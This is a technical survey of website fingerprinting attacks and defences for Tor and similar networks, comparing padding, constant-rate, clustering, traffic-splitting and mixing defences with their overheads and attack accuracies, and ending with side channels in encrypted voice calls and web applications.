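If a defence makes k equally likely pages produce exactly the same visible trace, an attacker can only guess which one the user opened, and the guess is right with probability 1/k. With ten pages, that is 10%, however good the classifier is. When some pages are more popular than others, the attacker's best guess is the most popular one. If that page accounts for 70% of the visits, the guess is right 70% of the time.

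Making every page look the same takes a lot of bandwidth, because the smallest page has to send as much data as the largest. Padding pages to match only the others in their group takes less. *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) shows that if n equally likely pages produce F different traces, the attacker's average success rate is F/n. A user opens a page from a group of m with probability m/n, and the attacker then guesses right with probability 1/m, so each of the F groups contributes 1/n.

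As an example, take six pages of 100, 120, 150, 300, 340 and 400 cells.

| Padding | Cells sent to load each page once | Extra data | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,410 | 0% | 100% |
| Two groups, padded to 150 and 400 | 1,650 | 17% | 33% |
| One group, padded to 400 | 2,400 | 70% | 17% |

This padding hides only size, and a real defence also has to match the order and timing of the cells.

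A defence can limit the attacker's average success rate and leave one page unprotected. If five of the six pages shared a trace and the sixth had its own, the average would still be 33%, but the attacker would recognise the sixth page every time. Cai and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, in which the limit has to hold for every page, but published limits are usually averages.

*Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) notes that Tamaraw's limit on recall does not limit precision. An attacker can ignore most traces and raise an alarm only for the few that are distinctive. *The One-Page Setting* reports that Tamaraw failed a stricter test based on recognising a single page.

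### Sending at a constant rate

Dyer and colleagues proposed BuFLO, the Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator, in 2012. It sends packets of one size at fixed intervals and fills them with dummy data when there is no real data to send. It continues for a set minimum time, or until the page has loaded if that takes longer.

Sending one cell every 20 milliseconds in each direction for at least ten seconds would increase the hypothetical news article described earlier from 183 cells to 1,000. In Dyer and colleagues' simulations with 128 sites, the setting that sent the most data used 5.2 times as much as normal and reduced the best attack to 5% accuracy. The setting that sent the least used 1.9 times as much as normal, and the best attack was 27% accurate.

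Cai and colleagues identify several weaknesses in BuFLO. A page that takes longer than the minimum time reveals its size, while small pages incur most of the overhead. The fixed rate also wastes data on slow sites, delays fast ones and does not adjust to congestion. They add that Dyer and colleagues meant BuFLO as a straw man, not as a finished design.

Congestion-Sensitive BuFLO (CS-BuFLO) is a version of BuFLO that adapts its rate to the site. Each change of rate reveals something about the site, so CS-BuFLO changes its rate only when the amount of data sent has roughly doubled. It bases the new rate on the median recent speed and rounds the interval between packets to a power of two. One version then adds dummy data until the total is also a power of two, so pages of different sizes often end at the same total.

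Cai and colleagues built CS-BuFLO into SSH, a common encrypted tunnel, and tested it on 200 popular sites. CS-BuFLO sent 2.8 times as much data as normal, and pages took 3.3 times as long to load as over plain SSH. The best attack was 21% accurate, compared with 75% on Tor. With a setting that sent 2.3 times as much data as normal, accuracy rose to 34%.

### Tamaraw

In *A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues (2014) found that BuFLO wasted data on hiding the number of outgoing packets and did too little to hide the number of incoming ones. Their defence, Tamaraw, corrects both faults. It sends cells at a constant rate in each direction, but more slowly in the outgoing direction because most of a page's data comes in. It then pads the number of cells in each direction to a multiple of a chosen number, L.

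In the earlier example, the news article and the page with a small map each had 180 incoming cells, but the article had 3 outgoing cells and the map page had 14. If L is 100 and pauses add no more than 20 dummy cells to the incoming traffic, both pages end with 200 cells in and 100 out, sent at the same times, so no classifier can tell them apart. But if pauses bring the map page above 200 incoming cells, Tamaraw pads it to 300, and the attacker can distinguish the pages by length. A larger L makes this less likely but adds more dummy data.

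To test Tamaraw, Cai and colleagues calculated the success of an ideal attacker instead of relying on any particular classifier. This attacker can distinguish any two pages unless they produce exactly the same traffic. The table gives the results for 800 sites.

| Defence | Extra data | Ideal attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Tor alone | 25% | 77.5% |
| BuFLO | 199% | 41.5% |
| Tamaraw | 199% | 3.4% |
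| Tamaraw with more padding | 687% | 0.4% |

At the 3.4% level, Tamaraw's overhead was about 31 times the lower bound that Cai and colleagues had derived for any defence. This ratio implies a theoretical minimum of roughly 6% extra data.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has since broken Tamaraw. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, write that attackers broke it using timing. But they describe Tamaraw only as length padding, although it also fixes when each cell leaves. Khajavi and Wang maintain that it is unbroken. That fits the design better, because an attack can do much better than chance without exceeding the limit. An imperfect implementation could still leak timing information.

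### Giving several pages one pattern

If the pages are known in advance, a defence can use less padding. Wang and colleagues proposed grouping pages and giving each group a supersequence, a pattern that contains every member's cells in their original order. If one page's cells run + − − + and another's run + + − −, both fit inside + + − − + with one dummy cell each. Finding the shortest supersequence for a large group is computationally hard, so they used approximations.

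Walkie-Talkie, which Wang and Goldberg introduced in 2017, makes the browser and the server take turns to send. A trace then becomes a simple list of burst sizes, and the defence pads two pages until their lists match. To pair the news article with the map page, it would take the larger burst at each step:

| Burst | Article (out, in) | Map page (out, in) | Both after padding (out, in) |
|---|---|---|---|
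| First | 1, 40 | 1, 10 | 1, 40 |
| Second | 2, 140 | 1, 50 | 2, 140 |
| Third | none | 12, 120 | 12, 120 |

Both pages would then use 315 cells, which is 72% more than the article needs and 62% more than the map page needs. Pairing similar pages adds less overhead, and the average was about a third in both data and delay.

In tests, attack accuracy has exceeded the limit proven for Walkie-Talkie. Khajavi and Wang list an accuracy of 93.9% for the Robust Fingerprinting attack, which would be impossible if every page shared its trace with an equally likely partner. The tested traffic therefore cannot have met the conditions of the proof. One condition is that the entire trace is available to the defence in advance. A randomised version does not need this but has no proven limit.

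Palette, from 2024, groups similar pages into clusters of at least k pages and shapes traffic in real time to fit the cluster's pattern. It judges similarity by the highest packet count in each short time slot across all loads of a page. Palette has no calculated limit on an attacker's success. The best published attack on it was 36% accurate, while the best published attack on supersequences was 29% accurate.

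A page outside the reference set is a problem for all of these designs, because nobody has prepared a pattern for it. People visit far more pages than any such set could include.

### Lowering Tamaraw's cost

Khajavi and Wang presented Adaptive Tamaraw at a network security conference in February 2026. It combines grouping with constant rates and can handle previously unseen pages.

The preparation starts with recorded loads of known pages. A program sorts each page's loads into up to six recurring patterns, because advertisements and other changing content can give one page several typical traces. It then combines patterns from different pages into groups of at least k, adding at each step the pattern that leaves an attacker the lowest chance of success after padding. Finally, it looks for sending rates that suit each group better than the general ones.

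When a user opens a page, the defence starts with the general rates because it has not yet identified the page. It runs two classifiers that researchers built as attacks, Holmes to predict the page and k-fingerprinting to predict the pattern. If they identify a group at the time set for that group, the defence switches to the group's lower-overhead rates. Otherwise it keeps the general ones. In one test, it chose the right group for 81% of loads, the wrong group for 9% and no group for 10%.

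An attacker can usually identify the group from the moment of switching and the new rates, so the proof assumes that the attacker knows it. Within a group, only the padded length still varies. Suppose that 60 of a group's 100 loads end at one length and 40 at another. The most common page at the first length accounts for 15 loads, and the most common page at the second accounts for 20. An attacker who always names the most common page for the observed length is right 35 times out of 100, and no classifier can do better. The overall limit on accuracy is the average of these limits across groups, and it holds only if the recorded loads are typical of future ones.

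The table gives results for the 95 sites from the Deep Fingerprinting study. Each figure is an average over 33 combinations of sending rates.

| Padding length and minimum group size | Ordinary Tamaraw (extra data, delay) | Adaptive Tamaraw (extra data, delay) | Limit on attacker's accuracy with Adaptive Tamaraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 100, k = 2 | 158%, 83% | 136%, 68% | about 75% |
| L = 100, k = 7 | 158%, 83% | 144%, 74% | 45% |
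| L = 1,000, k = 30 | 258%, 199% | 248%, 150% | under 17% |

Khajavi and Wang's summary reports a limit below 30% and a saving of 99 percentage points, but these come from different settings. The saving is the sum of two reductions for groups of two with L = 1,000, where extra data fell from 258% to 223% and extra delay from 199% to 135%. Savings at L = 100 were larger on a second data set, where groups of two reduced extra data from 151% to 100% and extra delay from 153% to 111%.

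In four tests with groups of seven and L = 100, the limit was between 35% and 43%, and a real attack, Robust Fingerprinting, came within two to five percentage points of it each time.

Most of the data savings disappeared on unfamiliar pages. Khajavi and Wang prepared the defence on about half of the sites and tested it on the rest. With extra delay held below 10%, ordinary Tamaraw needed 279% extra data and the adaptive version needed 277%, compared with 227% on familiar pages. The limit was lower for unfamiliar pages (31%) than for familiar ones (45%), possibly because the defence more often behaved like ordinary Tamaraw.

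Savings could also shrink on unfamiliar networks, because the defence depends on Holmes, which failed in the guard-relay study when the network changed.

### Limiting how much a trace reveals

Differential privacy offers a different guarantee. It allows traces to vary but limits how strongly any trace can favour one explanation over another. Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023) applied it to traffic in *NetShaper*, a system that organisations can install at the edge of their networks. For two similar streams of data, A and B, and any set R of visible traffic patterns, the guarantee is:

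P(R | A) ≤ e^ε × P(R | B) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Two streams count as similar if the data they carry differs by at most Δ bytes over any window of a chosen length.

NetShaper holds outgoing data in a queue and measures the queue's length at regular intervals. It adds random noise to the measurement and sends that number of bytes. If the noise is positive, NetShaper makes up the difference with dummy bytes, and if it is negative, some real data stays in the queue. The noise has a variance of (2Δ²/ε²) × ln(1.25/δ), so halving the per-interval ε doubles the typical size of the noise.

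The guarantee weakens as a stream gets longer, because every interval reveals a little more. The total ε grows roughly with the square root of the duration. If ε were 0.1 after one second, a pattern could be at most about 1.1 times as likely under A as under B, ignoring δ. After 100 seconds, ε would be about 1 and the limit would be about 2.7 times. The guarantee is also weaker for streams that differ by more than Δ.

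Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that strong guarantees require high overhead. They report that even small amounts of noise, which keep the overhead manageable, defeated the best classifiers they tried. But with so little noise, most of the evidence for the protection comes from tests against known attacks, the kind of evidence that Wang and colleagues distrust.

### Can an efficient system leak nothing?

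Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026) argue in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* that an efficient system always reveals something. Their proof compares two activities, such as opening two different pages, using a statistic such as the total number of bytes. It makes five assumptions:

- The average value of the statistic differs between the two activities by at least D before encryption and transmission.
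- Encryption, padding and transmission change the traffic by no more than C on average, on some scale of distance. This represents efficiency.
- Changing the traffic by one unit of distance changes the statistic by no more than s.
- The observer's measurements preserve at least a fraction ρ of any difference that remains.
- C is less than D/(2s).

Each average can move towards the other by no more than sC, so a gap of at least D − 2sC remains. If the two activities are equally likely, the information that the observer gains about which one took place is at least:

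I ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ(D − 2sC) / 2)² bits

In the researchers' example, ρ is 0.8, D is 1 and sC is 0.2. The observer gains at least 0.04 bits, and the best classifier is right at least 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The result depends most on the fifth assumption, that the system changes the traffic too little to hide the difference. The theorem therefore does not cover a defence with enough padding and delay. The proof shows that light shaping cannot hide a large difference, but not how much data or delay it would take to hide one completely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these constants from real traffic is still an open problem.

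### The burden on a volunteer network

Tor depends on volunteers' relays, and padding uses their capacity. In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (2015), Juarez, Perry and others doubted that defences based on BuFLO were viable for Tor. They noted that pages could take two to three times as long to load, and that BuFLO and CS-BuFLO more than doubled the amount of data transferred. Liu and colleagues cite a test on the real Tor network in which Tamaraw increased loading times by 78% and data transferred by 135%.

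Slow pages may also drive people away, which weakens anonymity because each remaining user has fewer others to hide among. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (Li, Guo and Hopper, 2018) explains that Tor keeps overhead low partly to attract more users, and allows some information to leak as a result. The Tor Project's *Sponsor2 2019 outcomes* describes a framework for defences that add cover traffic without delaying real content, which rules out constant-rate designs such as Tamaraw.

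Supporters of provable defences reply that a low-overhead defence is of little use if the next classifier defeats it, and that the overhead of their own designs is falling. The reductions so far do not remove the objection, however. With L = 100, groups of seven and the sending rates from the original Tamaraw paper, Adaptive Tamaraw still added 95% to the data and 47% to loading times, compared with 106% and 53% for ordinary Tamaraw. If everyone used it for all their traffic, relays that carried the padding would need almost twice their present capacity.

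Making the defence optional is more promising. If the users who generate one-twentieth of Tor's traffic turned it on, total traffic would rise by only about 5%. Khajavi and Wang suggest offering it as a pluggable transport, an add-on that disguises the traffic between a user and the first relay. The first relay would remove the padding, which would spare the other relays from carrying it but leave users unprotected from that relay's operator. The defence would still protect them from their internet provider.

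## Defences that add cheap noise or split traffic

Tor has not adopted any of the constant-rate defences, largely because of their overhead, and most designers have since looked for defences with less overhead. They argue that modest protection for every Tor user does more good than strong protection that nobody deploys.

*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* argued in 2015 for accepting some extra data but no deliberate delay. Users notice a delay at once, but the load on the network has to rise a good deal before they feel it, and Tor had spare bandwidth on the links where traffic enters. The paper also judged defences by how well they would work in realistic conditions, where rare visits and multiple tabs already hinder the attacker.

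A little noise can greatly reduce a classifier's precision in those conditions. With a recall of 0.90, a false-positive rate of 0.2% and 100 unmonitored visits for each monitored one, precision is about 0.82. If padding lowered recall to 0.70 and raised the false-positive rate to 1%, precision would drop to 0.41. But there is no proven limit on what a better classifier could recover from the noise, and several low-overhead defences have lost most of their effect within a few years.

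### WTF-PAD and the gaps between bursts

WTF-PAD adds dummy packets when traffic pauses during a page load. In the earlier example of a page with a small map, it would send a burst of dummy packets to hide the pause while the script starts up. It is based on adaptive padding, which Shmatikov and Wang originally designed to defend against attackers watching both ends of a connection.

One copy of the program runs on the user's computer and another on a cooperating relay. After sending a real packet, the program draws a random waiting time from a table of typical pauses between bursts. If another real packet arrives before then, the program sends it immediately and draws again. Otherwise it sends a dummy and switches to a table of the much shorter times between packets within a burst. It keeps sending dummies at those intervals until real data arrives or it draws an entry that means "stop".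 The designers filled both tables with times from about 4,000 popular pages, so a fake burst resembles an average real one.

In the original tests, WTF-PAD cut the best attack's accuracy from 91% to 20% while adding less than 60% extra data. Three years later, Deep Fingerprinting restored most of the lost accuracy. WTF-PAD can disguise longer-than-average pauses but not shorter ones, so the fastest stretches of a page load pass through almost unchanged.

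### FRONT and the start of the page

FRONT, which Gong and Wang introduced in 2020, concentrates its dummy packets near the start of a page load because older classifiers had relied heavily on that part. Wang also worked on the provable defences, so the two camps overlap. For each load, FRONT draws a random number of dummies and a random time scale, W, and scatters the dummies according to a Rayleigh distribution. The average share sent by time t is:

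1 − e^(−t² / 2W²)

If W is 3 seconds, dummy packets are most frequent at 3 seconds. About 39% have been sent by then, and 86% by 6 seconds. The next load of the same page gets a different number of dummy packets and a different W, so the two traces look less alike.

The noise is random, but an attacker who knows its distribution can estimate how many packets in any stretch of traffic are fake, as Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, a critical review of low-overhead defences. They trained a classifier on many simulated versions of each page load so that it would learn to ignore the padding. It was 82% accurate, compared with 95% on undefended traffic.

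### What the 2023 review found

Mathews and colleagues retested nine defences on 95 popular websites, using ten pages from each. They assumed that the attacker knows which defence is running and trains on traffic protected by it. Several of the original papers had assumed a weaker attacker.

| Defence | Method | Attack accuracy in the original paper | Attack accuracy in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
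| DFD | Lengthens each burst by a random percentage | under 15% | 94% |
| BANP | Adds noise calculated to fool a neural network | 16% or less | 90% |
| BiMorphing | Makes bursts resemble another site's | 19% | 81% |
| HyWF | Splits traffic between two internet connections | 36% | 57% |
| TrafficSliver | Splits traffic between several guards | under 16% | 5% |

The data sets differ, so the two columns are only roughly comparable, but a gap as large as DFD's needs another explanation. In DFD's own evaluation, the attacker was trained on bursts lengthened by a fixed percentage and tested on bursts lengthened by a varying one. In BANP's, the classifier never saw the noise in training, although an attacker could generate that noise with any user's copy of the software.

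The review found that Interspace gave the best security among defences that only add padding. Interspace refines the WTF-PAD idea, and its design began with a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated random variation and selection. It reduced attack accuracy to 76% while adding 98% more data, and FRONT reduced it to 82% while adding 48%. Mathews and colleagues doubted that Tor's developers or users would accept that much overhead for so little protection.

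These overheads also depend on how they are averaged. The 48% for FRONT is the extra data across all page loads combined, and a few large pages account for most of that total. Averaged page by page, the overhead was 339%. If a defence adds 1,500 dummies to a page of 100 cells and another 1,500 to a page of 10,000, the total rises by 30%, but the small page becomes sixteen times as large. A relay operator would care about the total, while someone reading small pages on a slow connection would care about the per-page average.

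In the open-world test, half of the visits were to monitored sites. At 97% precision, the best attack had 71% recall against FRONT and 69% against Interspace. Jollès, Wicky and colleagues later found in *Website fingerprinting on Nym* (2026) that the way this collection divides monitored from unmonitored sites gives the attacker an unfair advantage. When they corrected the division in their own experiment, an F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.61. The review's open-world figures may therefore make both defences look worse than they are.

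### Why results for FRONT still disagree

In results published in 2026, attacks on FRONT were between 54% and 96% accurate. The lowest figure comes from *Local Order Matters* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately used a small neural network that trains on an ordinary processor. The researchers gave it 350 loads of each of 95 sites and no timing information. It was 54.2% accurate with FRONT and 94.1% accurate without it. When they shuffled the cells within each trace and retrained the network, its accuracy with FRONT fell to 7.6%. The network had been relying on the order of the cells, and FRONT leaves the real cells in their original order.

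Jollès and colleagues found that the Tik-Tok attack, which combines packet direction with timing, had an F1 score of 0.65 with FRONT and 0.95 without it. *Understanding the Privacy-Preserving Potential of HTTP/2 Against Webpage Fingerprinting* (2026) imitated FRONT outside Tor, on HTTP/2 web connections. With the chosen defence settings, the strongest attack averaged an F1 score of no more than 0.593 on each of five data sets.

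The 96% comes from Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026), in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*. They used a newer classifier, Laserbeak, which reads several kinds of timing and volume information at once. Their simulator added fresh padding to a recorded page load each time it came up in training, and training continued until accuracy stopped improving. The lower figures therefore show how FRONT performs against an attacker with limited time or information, not against a determined one.

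### Thousands of disposable defences

Pulls and colleagues also proposed their own approach, which they call ephemeral defences. They generate a great many passable padding schemes and use a different one for each connection, instead of searching for one excellent scheme.

Each scheme runs in Maybenot, a framework that expresses a defence as a set of small state machines. When a packet arrives or leaves, a machine may move to a new state, where it may schedule a dummy packet or briefly hold back outgoing traffic. A program creates machines at random, simulates them on at most a few dozen recorded page loads, and keeps those whose extra data and delay fall within set limits. The researchers test how well the schemes protect users only afterwards, on the collection as a whole.

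Combining machines produces many more schemes. With 1,000 machines for the user's end, 1,000 for the other end and up to five running at each, the number of combinations is:

(C(1000, 1) + C(1000, 2) + … + C(1000, 5))² ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁵

Here C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k machines from 1,000. An attacker can't train on the exact scheme a victim will get, but can generate similar schemes and train on those.

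The researchers simulated seven defences on the same 95 sites that Mathews and colleagues used, and ran five attacks on each. The table shows the most accurate attack against each defence, first with the usual amount of training and then with the extended training described above. One of the defences, RegulaTor, shapes surges of incoming traffic to a preset pattern, using dummies and short delays.

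| Defence | Extra data | Extra delay | Best attack, usual training | Best attack, extended training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96% | 97% |
| FRONT | 73% | 0% | 91% | 96% |
| Interspace | 56% | 0% | 88% | 96% |
| Ephemeral, padding only | 59% | 0% | 75% | 94% |
| RegulaTor | 90% | 8% | 66% | 78% |
| Ephemeral, padding and delay | 98% | 68% | 26% | 78% |
| Tamaraw | 129% | 73% | 33% | 45% |

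Extended training erased nearly all the benefit of padding alone. Only the defences that also delay real traffic still gave substantial protection, which supports the researchers who thought low-overhead noise would not stay effective. Pulls and colleagues leave open whether any defence that only adds padding can be both efficient and effective. The version of Tamaraw tested here stops after a period without real data instead of padding to a multiple of a fixed length. It therefore reveals more about the length of the page load, so its figure does not refute Tamaraw's proof.

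Variety among the schemes also helped the attacker generalise. After extended training on ephemeral padding, Laserbeak was 93% accurate on traffic protected by Interspace, a defence absent from its training data, but only 34% accurate on traffic protected by FRONT.

RegulaTor's protection depended on careful tuning, although its low delay makes it look like the best option in the table. When the researchers kept the same settings and switched to the home pages of 100 other sites, the best attack on RegulaTor reached 94% with the usual amount of training. The ephemeral defence with delay held the best attack to 56% in the same test. The ephemeral defence's schemes are so varied that some suit almost any traffic.

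DeTorrent, by Holland and colleagues, chooses its padding with a neural network. At short intervals, the network sets the number of dummies to send based on recent traffic. During training, a competing network evaluates the result. Pulls and colleagues left DeTorrent out of their comparison. Such a network can't run as a state machine, as Holland and colleagues acknowledge, so it would not fit Tor's existing padding software.

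"No delay" in these comparisons means only that the defence never holds back a real packet. Dummy packets still use bandwidth, which can slow real data when the connection is limited. When Pulls and colleagues simulated a bottleneck, FRONT made page loads take 111% longer on the first set of sites, even after they had reduced its extra data to 18%. On the second set, page loads took 3% longer. They think their simulator may exaggerate such delays.

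### DAITA, the version people can use

Mullvad, a VPN company, offers these defences as DAITA, short for "Defense Against AI-guided Traffic Analysis". Pulls and colleagues developed it with the company and report that it had run for about a year as an optional feature, with thousands of users a day. DAITA makes all packets in the tunnel the same size and adds dummy packets according to a scheme that the VPN server assigns.

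In *DAITA version 2 now available on all platforms*, the vendor Mullvad says that version 1 applied the same rules to every connection, which made it easier for an attacker to prepare for them, and that version 2 picks from thousands of configurations. Mullvad also says that version 2 needs about half as many dummy packets for the same level of defence, but the announcement gives no measurements to support that claim.

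All the published evidence for protection comes from simulations. In those simulations, each page load had its own scheme, but a DAITA user keeps one scheme until the VPN reconnects and may open many pages before then. An attacker who watched for long enough might learn something about it. Pulls and colleagues maintain that DAITA protects people better than the same VPN without it, but concede that their changes to the VPN protocol probably make the traffic easier to censor.

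The number of DAITA users was growing, which shows that people will put up with this kind of defence. It is also easier to deploy on a VPN than on Tor, because a single company runs the VPN's servers and its customers already pay for the bandwidth.

### Splitting traffic between guards

Another approach lets each observer see only part of a page load. *TrafficSliver* (De la Cadena, Mitseva and colleagues, 2020) sends a user's traffic through several guards at once and rejoins it at a shared middle relay. It adds no dummy packets or deliberate delay. The version that worked best sends cells in batches of varying size and chooses a guard for each batch at random, with some guards more likely than others. Taking turns between guards does not hide enough.

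De la Cadena and colleagues report that this reduced the accuracy of every leading attack from more than 98% to less than 16%. A simpler version runs on the user's computer, so it needs no change to Tor. It sends requests for different parts of a page through different guards, which lowered detection by almost 50 percentage points.

Mathews and colleagues measured the 5% for TrafficSliver on page loads over the real Tor network, split between five guards. In an earlier simulation with about half as many sites, they reached 41% by creating 16 differently split copies of each training trace. They could not make such copies from real split traffic, so an attacker who collected a lot of it might do better than 5%.

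TrafficSliver protects against a guard operator but not against the user's internet provider, which carries all the pieces. HyWF divides traffic between two networks, such as home broadband and mobile, so neither provider sees all of it. However, a single relay puts the pieces back together, so that relay's operator can see all the traffic.

Using more guards also makes it more likely that one of them is hostile. If an attacker ran 5% of the guards and users picked them at random, a user with one guard would have a 5% chance of picking one of the attacker's. With five guards, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The attacker would see less of each user's traffic but some traffic from many more users.

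### Conflux

Tor now splits traffic itself, though for speed rather than privacy. Its system, Conflux, lets a user's software and the exit relay link two circuits that have different guards and middle relays but the same exit. Each end sends data along whichever circuit has the shorter round trip and room for more cells. The preferred circuit can change after as little as 50 kilobytes. If the second circuit fails, the traffic uses only one.

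Shadbeh and colleagues measured how splitting traffic with Conflux affects fingerprinting by a guard that sees only one of the two paths. They repeated their main test, training on visits from Australia and testing on visits from Canada. Deep Fingerprinting's F1 score fell from 0.939 without Conflux to 0.379 with it. In about 65% of the monitored visits, the guard carried less than half of the page's cells.

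Robust Fingerprinting sometimes beat Deep Fingerprinting on partial traffic. When the researchers trained the attacks on visits from the United Kingdom, whose delay to the guard was close to Canada's, Robust Fingerprinting scored 0.547 and Deep Fingerprinting scored 0.389. Robust Fingerprinting's packet counts seem to remain useful when part of the page is missing.

An attacker whose guard has a faster connection can recover much of the loss, because Conflux sends more traffic over the quicker path. To imitate such a guard, the researchers slowed the Canadian computer's connections to every other guard. With 128 milliseconds added to the round trip, their guard's median share of a page load rose from 42% to 76%. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Deep Fingerprinting's recall rose from 0.189 to 0.736 and Robust Fingerprinting's from 0.522 to 0.881.

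Most of the improvement came from seeing the beginning of the page more often. When the guard received only a later fragment, Deep Fingerprinting recognised fewer than one visit in ten. An attacker therefore gains most by being the faster guard when the page starts to load.

Shadbeh and colleagues call an advantage of 128 milliseconds moderate and achievable, but it would still depend on where the user is. The Canadian computer's round trip to the researchers' guard was about 68 milliseconds. If its other guards had started out about equally close, their round trips would have had to be nearly 200 milliseconds to create that advantage. An attacker can't choose which other guard a user has, but users keep their guards for months, so an advantage over a particular user could last.

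Conflux adds no protection against an internet provider that carries both paths, because the provider still sees all the traffic between the user and Tor. Shadbeh and colleagues therefore did not test this case separately.

### Why delays on Nym helped the attacker

Nym is an anonymity network that works differently from Tor. It sends each packet by its own random route through three computers called mixes, and each mix holds the packet for a random time before passing it on. The delays make it harder for someone watching the whole network to match packets going in with packets coming out. Nym users also send dummy packets, known as cover traffic.

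The delays did not hinder website fingerprinting when Jollès and colleagues tested them on a small Nym network of their own, with 58 websites and the cover traffic switched off. Tik-Tok's F1 score rose from 0.91 with no mixing delay to 0.97 with an average delay of 50 milliseconds at each mix, and to 0.98 with 100 milliseconds.

The attacker's position, between the user and the first Nym server, explains this result. A browser often sends new requests while the answers to earlier ones are still coming in. Without mixing, the two streams overlap on the user's connection, and small changes in network speed alter the order of requests and answers from one load to the next, which makes the page harder to recognise.

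At 100 milliseconds per mix, a request and its answer together spend an average of 600 milliseconds waiting. The answers arrive well after the requests have gone out, with no traffic in between, so the order of requests and answers hardly changes between loads. The waits are also much longer than the small fluctuations in network delay, which makes the total loading time more consistent.

RegulaTor and Tamaraw delay packets to fit a schedule before the attacker sees them. Nym's mixes act on requests after they pass the attacker, and they impose no pattern on the answers. With Nym's usual cover traffic on, the effect of mixing almost disappeared, and F1 scores stayed between 0.85 and 0.88 whatever the delay.

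Nym's public network resisted the attack better than the test network did. The attack's F1 score was 0.69 on a longer list of 79 sites, compared with 0.94 for Tor. Jollès and colleagues attribute this mainly to lost packets and uneven routes, not to Nym's defences. Pages took nearly 13 times as long to load over Nym as over a direct connection.

They then designed cover traffic for the exposed direction, from Nym to the user. Fake bursts, adapted from WTF-PAD for Nym, cut the F1 score on the test network from 0.87 to 0.39 with a moderate increase in data. Dummy traffic at a steady average rate in both directions cut it to 0.06, but required about nine times as much data as a direct connection. Nym's entry server would take part in both defences, so neither protects against whoever runs it.

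### What Tor runs today

Tor does use some padding. *Tor circuit fingerprinting defenses using adaptive padding* (2021) describes a framework that grew out of WTF-PAD and is now part of Tor. Pulls and colleagues list two defences that run in it, both for people connecting to onion services. One disguises the circuits that arrange an introduction to an onion service as circuits that look up its address. The other disguises the circuits that carry the service's traffic as ordinary ones. Both are meant to hide that someone is using an onion service, not which website they visit.

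Neither adding low-overhead noise nor splitting traffic works well. Pulls and colleagues could tell ordinary circuits from onion-service circuits 99.9% of the time using only the first 30 cells. Their ephemeral padding could lower that to 90%, but it raised the data needed to set up a circuit from 15 to 80 kilobytes and added 0.9 seconds.

The framework also restricts what Tor could add next. It can't delay real traffic, so it can't run RegulaTor or Tamaraw. Mathews and colleagues explain that FRONT does not fit either, because its padding rate depends on the time since the page began to load. Interspace would run without changes, and its padding could stop at the middle relay, which would protect users from their guard as well as their internet provider. But Interspace is one of the defences that Laserbeak defeated almost completely after extended training.

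Designers could avoid these restrictions by using a pluggable transport, which can delay traffic, but users would have to turn it on and connect through a special entry relay called a bridge. Mathews and colleagues expect most users would not do this.

Tor is rewriting its software in the programming language Rust, as Arti. In October 2025, *Arti 1.6.0 released* (wesleyac, 2025) announced experimental support for circuit padding and listed Tobias Pulls among the contributors. This gives Arti a way to run padding schemes, but the announcement does not say that any scheme against website fingerprinting is switched on.

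## What happened when the methods were applied to video, voice and DNS

Tor hides packet lengths by sending data in equal-sized cells. Many other services send packets whose sizes closely follow the content, and researchers have tried to infer that content with similar methods. They identified nearly every programme in a test of three streaming services, but missed half of the sentences they were looking for in phone calls. The reasons for this difference help predict which other services are exposed.

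### Sentences in encrypted phone calls

An internet phone program typically cuts speech into pieces of about 20 milliseconds, compresses each piece and sends it as a packet. Some programs save data with a variable bit rate, which gives some sounds more data than others. A vowel usually produces a larger packet than an "f" or an "s". The standard encryption for these calls did not change the packets' sizes, so an eavesdropper could see the sequence of sizes.

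In *Spot me if you can* (2008), Wright, Ballard and colleagues searched sequences of packet sizes for 122 chosen sentences. They did not need recordings of the sentences, because they estimated the packet sizes each one would produce from a pronunciation dictionary and examples of individual sounds. They then simulated calls by joining recordings of 168 speakers.

On average, they found 50% of the sentences, and 51% of their alarms were correct. When they set the alarm threshold in advance, as a real eavesdropper would have to, they found 32% of the sentences, and 75% of their alarms were correct. Long sentences were easier to find, because a short run of packet sizes is more likely to match by chance. They found one sentence, about keeping children away from contagious diseases, 99% of the time with no false alarms. But each simulated call contained only about 20 sentences, so the test can't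 show how many false alarms hours of ordinary conversation would produce.

Padding worked well. Rounding packet sizes up to multiples of 128 bits cut recall to 15% and precision to 16%, with 9% extra data. Rounding to multiples of 256 bits cut both to 4%, with 17% extra data. Real calls would need more extra data, because each person is silent much of the time and silence normally takes very small packets. Four years later, *Guidelines for the Use of Variable Bit Rate Audio with Secure RTP* (Perkins and Valin, 2012), an internet standard, suggested ways to reduce the problem.

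### Menus and search boxes

Web applications can reveal what a user does within a page. *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) reported that several prominent applications leaked detailed personal information despite encryption. A follow-up by some of the same researchers (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2010) listed family incomes and health profiles among the exposed data.

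The leak arises because an interactive page exchanges a little data with the server after each action, such as choosing from a menu or typing a letter. Ed Felten, a computer scientist quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *More Bad News for SSL* (2010), wrote that this made the old problem of revealing data sizes "much, much worse".

Suppose a search box fetches new suggestions after every letter. There are 17,576 combinations of three letters, probably too many to tell apart by the size of a single reply. But an eavesdropper who sees a reply after each letter has only 26 possibilities to consider at a time.

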